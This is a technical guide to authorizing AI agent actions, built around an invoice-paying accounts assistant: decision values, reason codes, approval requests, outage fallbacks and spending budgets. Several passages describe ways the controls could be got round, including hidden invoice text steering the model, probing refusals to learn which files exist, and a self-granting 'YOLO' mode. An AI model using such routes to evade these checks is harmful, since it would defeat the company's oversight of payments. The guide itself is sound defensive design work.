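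The judge can return "needs evidence" only when it also receives a short history of the task. This answer is for a call that serves the request but lacks an observation it depends on. The judge withholds the call and can name one tool to run first. It must choose from a fixed list of read-only tools and may not add arguments or instructions, so a manipulated judge has little room to steer the agent. For the €250 invoice, the judge could name the tool that reads the supplier's registration.

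### AADP's verdicts and reason codes

AADP has the largest set of answers in the table and the most detailed account of what each one requires, but it is only an individual Internet-Draft by one author. "Standards Track" on its first page is its intended status, but the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The September 2026 version, which expires on 5 March 2027, has the same verdicts and codes as the 20 August version.

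Saha defines the six verdicts by what the enforcement point has to do:

- `permit`: carry out the action and report the result exactly once.
- `deny`: do nothing, and send no report.
- `propose`: do nothing, and pass on the number of an approval request that the decision point has opened.
- `dry_run`: do nothing real, though a simulation is allowed.
- `observe`: go ahead with a read that has no outside effect, without having to report it.
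- `replay`: the decision point has already answered this request, so honour the first answer and do not act again.

Of the twelve reason codes, `passed` and `observe` accompany actions that may go ahead, and `dry_run` marks a rehearsal. Three apply when a person must approve the action, because the policy requires it (`tier_confirm`), the type of effect requires it (`effect_floor`), or nobody has registered a way to reverse the action (`no_compensating_command`). The other six are for refusals: `kill_switch` for a global stop, `default_deny` for an action type with no policy, `bounds` for an argument outside its limits, `budget_exhausted` and `rate_exhausted` for used-up budget and rate allowances, and `malformed` for a request the decision point cannot read.

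These codes separate some of the accounts assistant's six situations better than others.

| Situation | AADP's answer | What the code conveys |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to change bank details | `deny`, `default_deny` | No policy exists for this action |
| The manager has not approved the €400 invoice | `propose`, `tier_confirm` | A person has to approve |
| Two suppliers share the trading name on the €250 invoice | No standard code fits | The company needs its own code |
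| €350 remains for the €450 invoice | `deny`, `budget_exhausted` | Which limit blocks the payment, with details of what remains |
| The company ended the assistant's authority at noon | `deny`, `kill_switch`, if the company stops every agent | No standard code is specific to one withdrawn grant |
| The decision point is down | No verdict | The enforcement point follows its rule for outages |

If the company has no policy for changing bank details, the assistant gets the same code as for an action nobody has considered, so the clerk who reads the log cannot tell a deliberate ban from an oversight. The codes handle an ambiguous supplier name even less well, because `malformed` would suggest that the assistant wrote a bad request when the problem is the supplier list. Implementers may define their own codes, beginning with "x-" and a vendor's name, and the accounts office would need at least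 two, one for a missing or ambiguous fact and one for a withdrawn grant.

With only one code per answer, the decision point can't report that the €450 invoice lacks approval and would also exceed the daily limit. If it reports only the limit, the assistant waits until the next day, and nobody asks the manager for approval until then. If the answer listed every unmet condition, the office could deal with both at once. For software that expects a single code, the decision point could still mark one condition as the main reason.

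### A test for adding a value

Saha's rule against redundant verdicts is easier to apply in a slightly stricter form, in which a designer adds a decision value only if the enforcement point must do something different on receiving it. If only the agent or the reader of the log would behave differently, a reason code is enough. But if the enforcement point has to read the reason code to determine whether to pay, the code is serving as a decision value, and the designer should make it one.

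A check must return separate values for permit and deny, whatever a design calls them, because the enforcement point acts differently on each. It does not need to return XACML's other two decisions, NotApplicable and Indeterminate, if the enforcement point blocks on both, as it does under AuthZEN's default mapping. The decision point still needs both internally because they lead to different results when policies combine. The list of values a decision point returns can therefore be much shorter than the list it uses internally.

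ESCALATE and `propose` are useful as separate values if the enforcement point has to hold the action and bring the approval request to someone's attention. If it treated `propose` as an ordinary refusal, the finance manager would not know that an action was waiting for approval. If the agent requests approval itself, a denial that includes a way to ask is enough.

*SCAFFOLD*'s "test/review" has the opposite fault, because it combines a job for software, rerunning a test, with a job for a person, doing a review. An enforcement point that receives this answer cannot act on it without knowing which job is meant. The designer should either split the value or give both jobs to something else, so that the enforcement point only has to hold the action.

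ToolFence's review of a missing permission justifies a separate return value because it opens a proposal, which an ordinary denial does not. "Needs evidence" doesn't justify one, since the enforcement point withholds the call exactly as it would for a denial and the agent runs the suggested tool. A denial with a reason code and a field for the next step would carry the same information. A separate "needs evidence" value would be justified if the enforcement point fetched the supplier's country itself and then repeated the check.

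AADP's `observe` narrowly qualifies as a separate verdict because the enforcement point handles it differently: every `permit` requires a report, and an `observe` does not. But Saha also allows a minimal enforcement point that rejects every verdict except `permit` and `deny`. If the company bought one of these, and the decision point returned `observe` whenever the assistant tried to read an invoice, the assistant could not read the invoices it had to pay. A `permit` marked "no report needed" would avoid this, but AADP's current rules don't allow one.

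`dry_run` does not currently qualify as a separate verdict. Simulation is optional, so an enforcement point can treat the verdict as a refusal and still follow the rules, and `dry_run` already exists as a reason code. It would qualify if simulation were compulsory, which a company would need if it wanted to rehearse the assistant's payments before trusting it with money.

`replay` is the hardest of the six to justify. Suppose the decision point permits the €250 payment, the connection drops, and the enforcement point repeats its request under the same number. AADP's list of verdicts includes `replay` for this case, but its rules for repeated requests require the decision point to return the original verdict unchanged, with an optional field to mark the repeat, so `replay` would never appear. Returning `replay` could also leave the invoice unpaid, because if the first answer was lost, "do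 not act again" would stop an enforcement point that had not yet acted. Each permit has its own number and is good for one attempt, so the enforcement point can tell from its own records whether it has used that permit.

For the accounts assistant, this leaves `permit`, `deny` and one value indicating that approval is needed. The check can attach conditions on a payment, such as a deadline, to the permit as obligations.

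### Values the enforcement point does not recognise

A decision point and its enforcement points are rarely updated on the same day. Suppose a new version of the decision point returns `permit_partial` to an older enforcement point, meaning that the assistant may pay €350 of the €450 invoice. An enforcement point programmed to "pay unless the answer is deny" pays the full €450, while one programmed to "pay only if the answer is permit" pays nothing, and somebody notices that the software needs an update. The two rules behave identically until the new value arrives, so ordinary tests will not distinguish them. A reviewer should send a made-up value to every enforcement point and check that no money moves.

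Saha makes the same distinction in AADP's rules for new versions. Recipients must ignore unknown fields, but an unknown verdict or obligation must block the action. Unknown reason codes need no such rule if the enforcement point never acts on codes. An agent that receives one may choose a poor next step, but the payment stays blocked.

The danger is greatest in translation, where a catch-all setting can determine how a value nobody planned for is handled. Even if an administrator changes the defaults in the XACML mapping, they have to list each decision that should become true, and any decision they leave out becomes false.

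### When the decision point itself fails

A request that the decision point cannot read should still get an explicit denial. In AADP, a missing field or a value of the wrong type produces `deny` with the code `malformed`. If the decision point crashed instead, programmers would have to make every enforcement point treat the crash as "do not pay", and eventually one of them would make a mistake.

A fault in the decision point itself, such as being unable to open a spending ledger, needs a different answer from a routine denial, which would hide the defect. Saha treats such a decision point as unreachable. The web version of AADP returns every verdict, including `deny`, with the status code for success and reserves error codes for failures, so monitoring software can distinguish verdicts from failures without reading the message.

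AADP's rule for repeated requests adds a practical reason not to record the ledger failure as a denial. A decision point must give the same answer whenever a request returns under the same number. If it recorded the failure as a denial, a retry an hour later would also be denied, even though the ledger was working again and the payment was allowed.

When a policy is unavailable, the algorithm in *Before the Tool Call* attaches a separate code, `oap.fail_closed`, to its DENY, so someone reading the codes could tell an outage from a refusal under the policy. A dashboard that counted only decisions would show the outage as an increase in refused payments.

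Failure should have its own signal under the test for new values, because the enforcement point must respond differently. Besides blocking the payment, it has to alert an operator and try again later. It may also have a fallback. AADP requires each company to choose one of three fallbacks in advance: stop everything, which Saha recommends; continue with a stored list of simple permissions; or let every action through, which must never be the default. The stored list must not include anything that depends on a budget, an approval or an obligation. During an outage, the accounts assistant could therefore keep reading invoices if the list allowed it, but even the €250 payment would have to wait, because it counts towards the daily limit.

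## Missing permission: refusing, asking and recording an approval

When the assistant tries to pay the €400 invoice, the decision point must refuse because the finance manager has not approved the payment. This refusal should lead to a request for approval. Other refusals need different responses, depending on whether authority, a fact or a policy is missing, or the decision point failed to answer.

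### What is missing and who can supply it

The assistant lacks authority to make the €400 payment. The company's rules cover the payment and the decision point has every fact it needs, so looking up more information would not change the answer. Only the finance manager can grant that authority. The right response is a requestable denial, which is a refusal that includes a way to request approval.

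The €250 invoice doesn't identify the supplier, because two suppliers on the list share its trading name. The grant already allows a €250 payment to either of them, so there is nothing to approve. The refusal should name the missing fact so that the clerk or a trusted record can supply it. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) keeps this case out of the approval process and points instead to partial evaluation, in which the decision point applies the facts it has and returns the conditions that remain. If the enforcement point sent this invoice to the finance manager too, the manager might approve a payment to a supplier nobody had identified.

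AADP denies an action with `default_deny` when no policy covers it, as might be the case for setting up direct debits. The assistant should not request approval here, because a manager asked about one direct debit would in effect be deciding whether the assistant may set them up at all, before anyone had chosen a limit or a list of suppliers. The refusal should go to whoever writes the company's policies, and the assistant should drop the step in the meantime.

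### When the decision point cannot be reached

If the decision point doesn't respond, there is no decision, and neither the manager nor the clerk can make one in its place. The enforcement point must follow whichever of AADP's three fallbacks the company chose in advance.

Under `fail_closed`, all three invoices wait. The €400 invoice waits even if the manager approved it before the outage, because an approved payment still needs a fresh decision. If an invoice has to be paid that day, a person with authority over the bank account can pay it directly.

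Under `fail_static`, the fallback with the stored list, Saha requires the enforcement point to keep evidence of what it allowed and deliver that evidence once the decision point is back. The list is a snapshot, so if the company orders every agent to stop during the outage, the enforcement point may not receive the order and will keep allowing reads. A maximum age for the list would be a sensible addition.

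`fail_open` lets every action through, including a change of bank details. It also gives an attacker a reason to take the decision point offline, since actions it would have refused would then be allowed. The setting might suit a system where blocking an action is more dangerous than anything the agent could do, but paying invoices late is rarely that dangerous.

### A refusal with a way to ask

The June announcement that made COAZ a working group draft also made McGuinness's approval profile one. The profile extends the AuthZEN interface. The OpenID Foundation's example was an agent that attempts a vendor payment above a set threshold, which is nearly the same as the €400 case.

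Suppose the assistant tries to pay invoice 2088 at 10:00. The decision point returns an ordinary denial with an extra object, `access_request`. The identifiers here are invented.

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-5501",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "finance_manager",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:10:00Z"
    }
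  }
}
```

The decision is still false, so the enforcement point must not make the payment. The extra object only means that the company has a process for requesting the missing authority. If the object is absent, the enforcement point must assume that it cannot request that authority, whatever else the response contains.

The enforcement point has until 10:10 to send a request to the access request service, which manages approvals and can be part of the decision point itself. The service rejects later requests, with a small allowance for clock differences. After a rejection, the assistant would have to attempt the payment again, which produces a new decision based on current facts.

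The request repeats the principal, the invoice and the operation, and includes the evaluation number from the denial. The service uses this number to check that the decision point refused this payment. Without the check, a faulty enforcement point could use the refusal of one payment to request approval for another. If the service cannot read the decision point's records, the decision point can issue a signed token that identifies the refused action, and the enforcement point passes it to the service unchanged.

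A request can also include a business reason or the answers to a form. If the form asks for a purchase order number that the assistant doesn't have, the enforcement point must not invent one. It can ask a person, pass the request to another authorized component, or abandon the request.

The service replies with a task handle, which consists of an identifier and an address for checking progress. The assistant can then move on to another invoice. If its software restarts or a different instance takes over, the new process can continue with the same handle, provided it has its own authorization. A stranger who obtains the handle learns nothing from it. The enforcement point can check progress at growing intervals of up to a minute, or wait for a notification.

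At 11:30 the finance manager approves the payment. The task's status changes from `pending` to `approved`, and the service returns an approval with an identifier and an expiry time, such as 17:00. The enforcement point then sends the payment to the decision point again, as a new request with the approval attached, and makes the payment only if the decision point returns true.

McGuinness leaves open how a decision point knows which refusals to mark as requestable. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, as part of a system that controls where an agent may send information. When the system blocks a call, it searches for registered ways to clear the block, such as an approval, a step that has to happen first, or a tool that removes confidential details, and lists them in the refusal. If it finds none, none is registered and a request would be pointless. In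 the accounts office, the search would find the manager's approval for the €400 payment and nothing for a change of bank details. The search covers only what the designers registered, so it cannot be used to predict a change in an outside system.

These lists seem to help agents finish their work. In 20 simulated office scenarios, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its attempts with the lists and 35% without them. No attack succeeded in either setup. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the scenarios partly to test recovery from refusals, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary office work.

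### Why an approval is not a key

Between the refusal at 10:00 and the second request at 11:31, the clerk may pay the invoice by hand, or the company may take the supplier off its list. If the approval released the money by itself, the enforcement point would pay anyway. McGuinness gives this as the reason for requiring a new evaluation. Approvals often take minutes or days, so the decision point has to apply the policy and facts that hold when the payment is about to go out, including the manager's approval.

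The decision point may therefore refuse an approved payment. The profile defines five reason codes for this, each with a recommended next step:

| Reason code | How it could arise with the €400 payment | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The assistant tries again at 18:00, an hour after the approval ended | Request a new approval |
| `out_of_scope` | The call now refers to a different invoice | Request approval for that invoice |
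| `grant_pending` | The manager has approved, but the company's systems have not finished recording the new permission | Wait and retry |
| `policy_denied` | The supplier is no longer on the company's list | Stop |
| `approval_unverifiable` | The decision point cannot match the approval to any record | Stop |

None of these codes fits a used-up daily payment limit well. `policy_denied` is the closest, but its default next step is to stop, even though the payment could go out the next day. A company that uses the profile for payments should override the default or define another code.

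Knowing an approval's identifier does not give a caller the right to pay. The decision point has to check that the approval belongs to this caller and covers this invoice, this operation and the relevant context. In AuthZEN, the context holds extra facts about a request, which could easily include the payment amount. The approval covers only the context facts that the decision point has explicitly listed as relevant. If the amount is in the context but not listed, an approval to pay invoice 2088 would fit a call for €4,000 as well as one for €400, and only another check, such as a comparison with the ledger, would catch the difference. The designer should either list the amount or make it a property of the resource or the action, which the approval always covers.

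### From pending to consumed

An approval in AADP begins as pending and becomes approved, denied or expired. The decision point must change it to approved in a single step, so that a second approval of the same request fails, and must reject an approval that comes after the deadline. It also records who approved and when. Once the enforcement point returns with the approval in a new request and the decision point has decided that request, the approval is consumed and cannot support another payment.

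McGuinness's profile has no consumed state. By default, an approval can support any number of matching requests until it expires. This suits the profile's own example, in which one approval gives an agent seven days' use of a group of customer-database tools, but it is dangerous for payments. If the assistant paid the €400 invoice twice on one approval, the €800 total would still be within the daily limit, so the limit would not stop the second payment. A company that uses the profile can prevent this by having its decision point record each approval as used and ignore it from then on.

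Under AADP's rule as worded, any decision on the resumed request uses up the approval, even a refusal. Suppose the manager approves the €450 invoice when only €350 of the daily limit remains. The decision point refuses the payment, and the assistant has to ask the manager for the same approval again the next day. Using up the approval only when the decision point permits the payment would avoid this repeat request and still prevent a second payment. APPA uses up the approval in the same step that sends the call. If the connection then fails, the approval is gone and nobody knows whether the payment went through. A later section discusses this problem.

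AADP and APPA also differ in how closely the later call must match the one the person approved. AADP requires an "equivalent" action but does not define the word, so an implementation that compared only the supplier and the type of action could accept a different amount. In APPA, the system writes out the call with every value filled in, and the approval applies only to that exact text. If the model changes a value afterwards, it loses the approval, and the approval gives no authority over the next call. Approvers also have a limit set in advance, so someone who can approve payments up to €5,000 could not approve one for €6,000.

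Exact matching can cause needless approval requests. If the written-out call includes the time of the attempt, the assistant's next attempt will never match the approved call. McGuinness advises leaving out timestamps and other values that change by themselves. The supplier's bank account number should stay in, because a change to it is a reason to ask again.

The manager should see the same values that the approval covers, taken from the action description. AADP's request also includes a rationale, usually written by the model. Saha allows this rationale as evidence but never as an input to the decision, though it may still influence the person approving. For example, text hidden in an invoice could lead the model to write a persuasive reason for a fraudulent payment. The approval page should therefore show the supplier, account and amount first, and label the reason as written by the assistant.

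After the approval, the record for the €400 payment might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approval | A-31, in answer to request R-90 |
| Refused evaluation | eval-5501, at 10:00 |
| Principal and agent | The company; the accounts assistant |
| Action | Pay invoice 2088, €400, to supplier S-117 and the bank account in that record |
| Approver | The finance manager, after a fresh login |
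| Approved at | 11:30 |
| Valid until | 17:00 |
| Uses | One, for this exact payment |
| Status | Approved, not yet consumed |

When the assistant resumes the payment under AADP, its enforcement point sends a new request that has a new number and refers to the approval, because the old number would only return `propose` again. Alternatively, the decision point can resume the payment itself as soon as the manager approves, provided it re-evaluates the payment. AADP's reference implementation works the second way, and as of August nobody had tested the first in working software. If the company withdraws the approval before 17:00, the new evaluation has to take that into account.

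### Requests for more authority in other protocols

The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account. If the assistant's token allows it to read invoices but not make payments, the payment server can refuse with the error `insufficient_scope` and list the scopes the call needs. The client can then request a new token with those scopes, which usually means asking the signed-in user to agree.

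This works for a broad permission such as "make payments", but ordinary scopes are too coarse, so the error can't specify that this particular payment needs approval. The signed-in clerk would probably be the one who agrees, and the new token would also cover later payments. Saha adds that a token doesn't record how much of a budget the agent has spent or whether an approval it relies on has expired.

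RFC 9470, the OAuth standard for step-up authentication, lets a service refuse a request because the user's login is too weak or too old. The service can state how strong and how recent the login must be. The user logs in again, and the client retries with a new token. In the accounts office, this is most useful for the finance manager. The approval page could require a fresh login, so that someone else can't approve payments from a computer the manager left unlocked. It would not help the clerk, because logging in again confirms the clerk's identity but doesn't add any permissions.

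The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents hand tasks to one another. If the accounts assistant passed a payment to a bank's agent, that agent could put the task into the state `auth-required`, which means the task needs further authentication or authorization before it can continue. The task stays open, much as it does with the approval profile's task handle. But the state alone does not identify who must approve, tie the approval to one refused payment, or require a new decision afterwards. The two agents' operators must settle those details in the accompanying messages or in advance.

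A company could combine several of these, using `insufficient_scope` to obtain general permission to use the payment server, a requestable denial to obtain approval for one payment, and step-up authentication to confirm that the finance manager gave that approval. In the base version of McGuinness's profile, an approval leads only to a new decision. A later extension would have to define how it could lead to a new token.

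### What the agent does after the refusal

None of these messages determines what the model does next. AC4A lets the user choose among four modes:

- Ask: the agent asks the user for the missing permission and, where it can, shows exactly which access the system refused.
- Skip: the agent suggests a way around the protected resource or asks how to proceed.
- Infer: a model drafts the missing permission, and the user has to confirm it.
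- YOLO: a model drafts the permission and puts it into force by itself, and the agent retries until the call succeeds.

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, provided that the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer uses a model that hidden instructions could manipulate. The user still has to confirm the drafted permission, but someone who expects it to cover one €400 payment may not notice that it covers every payment to that supplier. Sharma and Grossman say that YOLO has no security beyond its log, and they suggest it for experiments or for cases where a later audit is enough.

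The modes are instructions in the model's system prompt, so the model may not follow them. This matters less in the first three modes, because AC4A keeps the call blocked until a person changes the permissions. In YOLO, a refused call can go ahead without a person changing them.

The accounts assistant needs different modes for different refusals. Ask suits the €400 invoice, where Skip could be harmful because it might lead the assistant to split the payment. Skip suits a payroll file that the assistant cannot open and doesn't need. The reason code should therefore determine the assistant's instructions. In case the assistant doesn't follow them, the decision point should also treat part-payments of one invoice as a single amount.

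### Floods of requests and habitual approval

An agent can produce requests much faster than a person can read them. Saha warns that too many requests can overwhelm the approver, and recommends limiting how often an agent can trigger them and setting a deadline for each. An assistant that repeats every refused payment will fill the queue even if nobody attacks the system. McGuinness's profile reduces such duplicates by letting the enforcement point mark each request with a key. If the request arrives again with the same key, the service returns the existing task handle, and the manager sees only one request.

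A person who gets many requests may also stop reading them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They argue that people tend to approve broad increases in authority to get on with their work. The figure fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a careful reader would have approved the same share if 93% of the prompts were for reasonable actions. To detect habitual approval, we would need to know how many of the approved actions users should have refused. The accounts office could test for it by occasionally adding a request with the wrong bank account and seeing whether the manager notices.

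The best remedy is to send the manager fewer requests. One rule in AADP is that nobody should be asked to approve an action whose values already break policy. If a payment is above a fixed maximum that no approval can lift, the decision point should refuse it outright. McGuinness lists other methods:

- rules that approve low-risk requests automatically
- standing permissions agreed when the company sets up the agent
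- one approval that covers a whole class of actions for a period
- a batch of related requests that the approver handles together

Each of these saves the manager time by reducing the attention each payment gets. An approval for "all payments to supplier S-117 this month" would remove many requests, but it would also cover a fraudulent invoice in that supplier's name. It is closer to a new grant than an approval, and the company should review it as a grant. A batch leaves the manager more control if they can refuse one invoice and approve the rest. The profile allows this because it tracks each item separately.

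Parkinson and colleagues propose giving agents a budget for extra authority that refills over time. Each repeated request would use more of the budget than the last, and an agent that ran out would send its owner a single combined request. Persistent demand could prompt the owner to consider a larger permanent grant. This is a research proposal that they have not tested. It depends on the agent's planner asking for less as requests use more of the budget, which they acknowledge is uncertain.

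### What a refusal reveals

A helpful refusal can give information to the wrong person. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the assistant try to open a file called "Planned acquisition of Brandt". If the answer is "approval required" for a real file and "not found" for a made-up name, an attacker who can see the assistant's replies can test names one by one to learn which files exist.

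The company can prevent this by giving the same plain denial for files that don't exist and files whose existence is secret. Similarly, McGuinness's profile uses one error for task handles that don't exist and those the caller isn't allowed to see. Lists of things an agent can request must also leave out anything this requester could not obtain.

Details of limits can be just as useful to an attacker. A dishonest supplier who sees the €300 threshold in a refusal learns that an invoice for €299 will go through without review. The budget details in an AADP answer help the accounts office plan its payments, but they could also help an attacker plan fraudulent ones.

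The remedy is to send different details to the model and to the company's staff. The model needs only an instruction to move on to other work because the payment is waiting for approval. It does not need the threshold, the manager's name or the approval's identifier, and McGuinness advises enforcement points not to pass such identifiers to other software. The full reason can go into a log that staff can read. With less information to plan around, the model may attempt a few more payments that will fail, so the company has to weigh secrecy against those failed attempts.

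### When nobody answers

The finance manager may be on a flight when the request for the €400 payment arrives. The approval profile and AADP both let the request expire, and an expired request gives no permission. As with unknown decision values, the enforcement point must not make the payment if it doesn't recognise the request's status. If it cannot find out the status, McGuinness recommends blocking the payment.

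A rule such as "pay if nobody objects within two hours" would defeat the purpose of the €300 threshold, because the assistant, or anyone who could influence it, could avoid review by sending the request at night. The record would also fail to distinguish payments the manager read and accepted from those the manager never saw.

The company should name a deputy in advance and give that person the authority to approve. The access request service must then check that whoever answers is eligible. In particular, nobody should approve their own request, so a clerk who asked for the payment cannot stand in for the manager. McGuinness also allows software, including a language model, to answer requests under the same eligibility rules. Letting software approve in the manager's absence changes the company's policy on who may approve a payment. The company should make that change openly, before the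 manager leaves, and the record should show that software gave the approval.

The profile allows a request to be marked for emergency treatment. The service can then send the request to more people, make any approval expire sooner and require a review afterwards. Even with the mark, the payment has to wait until someone approves it.

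## Partial permission: limits, conditions and shared budgets

The company's grant lets the assistant pay suppliers, but only those on the list and only up to €1,000 a day. A permission can be partial in five different ways, and each needs its own representation.

| What limits the permission | In the accounts office | What the contract records | What the check returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument values | Only suppliers on the list | A constraint on one field | A denial that names the field |
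| An obligation | Pay, provided the money leaves before noon | A condition for the enforcement point to meet | A permit with the obligation attached |
| A remaining condition | Pay, if the supplier's country is not under sanctions | The full rule | A denial with the part of the rule still open |
| A quantity | €1,000 a day in total | A budget, with a ledger of what the assistant has used | A denial with the amount left |
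| Some steps of a larger action | Two of the three invoices | Whether the action is divisible | One decision for each step, or one for the whole |

None of these needs a "partly" decision value. The enforcement point should carry out the exact action requested or do nothing. If it lowered an amount, it would make a payment that nobody had proposed. When a smaller payment would be acceptable, the decision point refuses the larger one and the assistant sends a new request.

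### Constraints and obligations

A constraint is a test on one field of the action description. In AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, the *Payment Mandate* defines ready-made constraints on the amount, payee, payment instrument and date, among others. A payment must pass every constraint the user has set. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the software that checks a payment to treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed.

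Units are easy to get wrong. AP2 expresses a payment's amount in whole cents, so €300 is 30000. It also defines the amount constraint in cents, yet the accompanying example has a maximum of 100.50. The budget constraint has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one program wrote the company's daily limit as 100000 cents and another read the figure as euros, the assistant could spend €100,000 instead of €1,000. In AADP, Saha requires decimal strings such as "12.50", which also avoids rounding errors. He recommends rejecting any argument the policy does not define. Otherwise, the assistant could get around a limit on `amount` if the payment tool also accepted a `surcharge` field.

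An obligation concerns what the enforcement point does. AADP defines four: report the result, keep what is needed to reverse the action until a given time, act before a deadline (`execute_within`), and run the action in an isolated environment. If the permit for the €250 payment has a noon deadline and the bank connection is not ready until 12:01, the permit is void and the enforcement point reports `not_attempted`.

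The deadline and the isolated environment can stop a bad action because they apply before or during it. A duty to report comes due after the money has left, so failing to report does not reverse the payment, and the company has to watch for missing reports. Under Saha's test, a new obligation type passes if the enforcement point can produce evidence that it complied and the decision point can check that evidence. For example, "pay before noon" passes, but "pay only if the invoice looks genuine" does not.

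### Returning the part of the rule that is still open

Suppose the company's rule for a payment has three parts:

supplier on the list AND country not under sanctions AND (amount ≤ €300 OR manager's approval)

The €250 invoice could come from either of two suppliers. Both are on the list, so the first part is true either way, and the amount makes the third part true. Partial evaluation returns the remaining part, "country not under sanctions", as the residual condition.

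The enforcement point could look up the country and test the condition itself, but then two components would be applying the company's policy. It is safer to identify the supplier from a trusted record and send a new request that includes this fact. The decision point can then also take account of anything that has changed since its first answer. The daily limit had room for €250 when the decision point returned the residual condition, but that amount was not reserved, and another payment may have used it since. The enforcement point should therefore never check only the residual condition before a payment that counts towards a budget.

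Residual conditions also help with searches. If the assistant asks which invoices it may pay without specifying one, the residual is a filter, such as "amount up to €300 and supplier on the list". The ledger software can apply this filter to every open invoice at once.

### Checking and reserving in one step

The daily limit depends on every payment the assistant makes, so the decision point has to keep count. The amount available for a new payment is:

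available = limit − spent − reserved

A reservation is an amount set aside for one permitted payment so that no other payment can use it. Suppose the assistant has paid €250 and the manager has approved both larger invoices. The requests for €400 and €450 arrive in the same second. If the decision point checks the limit first and updates the ledger later, it may compare each request with the same €750 and permit both, for a total of €1,100. The decision point therefore has to check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. It then compares the second request with what remains after the first reservation, and refuses it.

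*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, distinguishes preflight checks from reservations. A preflight check rejects an action that would exceed the budget, but it doesn't set aside any budget for an action that fits. A reservation sets aside the most an action could use, and the system later settles it against actual use. For a dollar invoice worth about €200, the decision point might reserve €206 to allow for changes in the exchange rate, then return €3 to the budget when the bank charges €203. In *Agent libOS*, a budget limits how much permitted work can run, but having budget left doesn't give an agent permission to act.

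One payment may draw on several budgets. Suppose €750 remains for the day, but a separate monthly limit for one supplier has only €300 left. If a program reserves €400 from the daily budget before checking the supplier's limit, it holds that money for a payment that cannot go through. Even if it releases the money a moment later, a €450 request that arrives in between will fail, although the daily budget could have covered it. Saha requires the decision point to check every budget before it reserves from any, and to leave all of them unchanged if one check fails.

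Separate budgets for each payee also need an overall limit. The payment vendor Dakota warns in its documentation that when payees have their own budgets, adding one raises the total an agent can spend, even if nobody changes an amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule has an overall limit. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

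Reservations have to end somehow. If an enforcement point obtains permits and never reports back, the reserved money stays out of reach although nothing has been paid. Saha points out that an attacker could use up a whole budget this way, and the bank statement would show no sign of it. Under AADP, when a permit has a deadline and no report arrives in time, the decision point must void the permit, release the reservation and record that it did so. A short deadline limits the damage but can also void permits for slow, legitimate payments. (A payment that may have gone out without a report is harder, and a later section deals with it.)

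### Why the €450 invoice fails

Here is the day's ledger if the payments arrive one after another:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | €0 | €0 | €1,000 |
| The decision point permits the €250 payment | €0 | €250 | €750 |
| The bank confirms it | €250 | €0 | €750 |
| The decision point permits the approved €400 payment | €250 | €400 | €350 |
| The assistant asks to pay €450 | €250 | €400 | €350 |

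The last request is €100 too large. In AADP the denial has the code `budget_exhausted` and should include an object like this:

```
"budget": {
  "name": "payments.daily",
  "dimension": "EUR",
  "limit": "1000.00",
  "remaining": "350.00",
  "window": "24h"
}
```

The object leaves unclear whether a "24h" window starts at midnight or covers the last 24 hours. If it starts at midnight, the assistant can spend €1,000 just before and another €1,000 just after, so the contract should specify which one the company means. The object also has no field for reserved money. If the bank rejects the €400 payment, the available amount returns to €750, which is enough for the €450 invoice. An assistant that knew the €400 was only reserved would try again in a few minutes instead of the next day.

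The €450 invoice also lacks the finance manager's approval. If the assistant is designed to request it straight away, the manager might approve the payment and tell the supplier that the money is coming, only for the new evaluation to refuse the payment and, under AADP's rule, use up the approval.

AADP's rule against seeking approval for an action that already breaks policy doesn't strictly cover this invoice, because the rule refers to the action's parameters. Those are within bounds here, and the payment fails only because of what the assistant spent earlier. The reason for the rule still applies, so the decision point should run a preflight check on every budget before it opens an approval request.

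The assistant can still make two useful requests. It can ask the manager to approve a payment dated tomorrow, with an approval that lasts until then. Or it can ask whoever controls the daily limit to raise it by €100 for today. Raising the limit changes the grant, so the request should be described that way to the person who answers it.

### Divisible and indivisible actions

Paying €350 of the €450 invoice would fit the budget but would still need the manager's approval, because the €300 threshold applies to the whole invoice. A part-payment of €300 would need approval for the same reason.

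Approval alone is not enough either, because the contract must also permit invoice payments to be split. Most companies would not want this by default, since a supplier may treat a part-payment as late and somebody has to track the unpaid €100. If the contract doesn't mention splitting, the payment should therefore be treated as indivisible.

The same choice arises when one task has several steps. The designer should ask what state the company would be in if the first step succeeded and the second did not. Suppose the assistant has to buy dollars and then use them to pay an American supplier. If the decision point permits the purchase but refuses the payment, the company is left with dollars it needed only for that payment. The contract should therefore require all-or-nothing authorization, in which the decision point checks both steps and reserves whatever they need before the first one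 runs. Execution can still stop halfway if the bank fails between the steps, and selling the dollars again is a new action that needs its own permission and may lose money.

The three invoices are different because each can be paid without the others, so the contract can allow the agent to pay only some of them. The contract should also set the order of payment, because the daily limit doesn't cover all three. For example, the company could put the earliest due date first and break ties by paying the oldest invoice first. If the contract sets no order, the model chooses one, and text hidden in an invoice could cause it to put that invoice first.

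Approvals can be partial too. Suppose the assistant sends the €400 and €450 invoices to the manager in one request at the start of the day, when both would fit. If the manager approves the €400 invoice and rejects the other, McGuinness's profile gives the whole request the status `partial`. The enforcement point must not treat `partial` as permission for anything. It must read each item's status and result, then send each approved item to the decision point separately.

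This works well for requests that can be split, but the profile cannot re-evaluate several items together. Even if the manager approved both the dollar purchase and the payment that follows it, the decision point could permit one and refuse the other a minute later. The company would have to build the joint check itself.

### Passing on less authority than one holds

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent needs some of the first one's authority. Attenuation means that the second agent receives no more authority than the first held.

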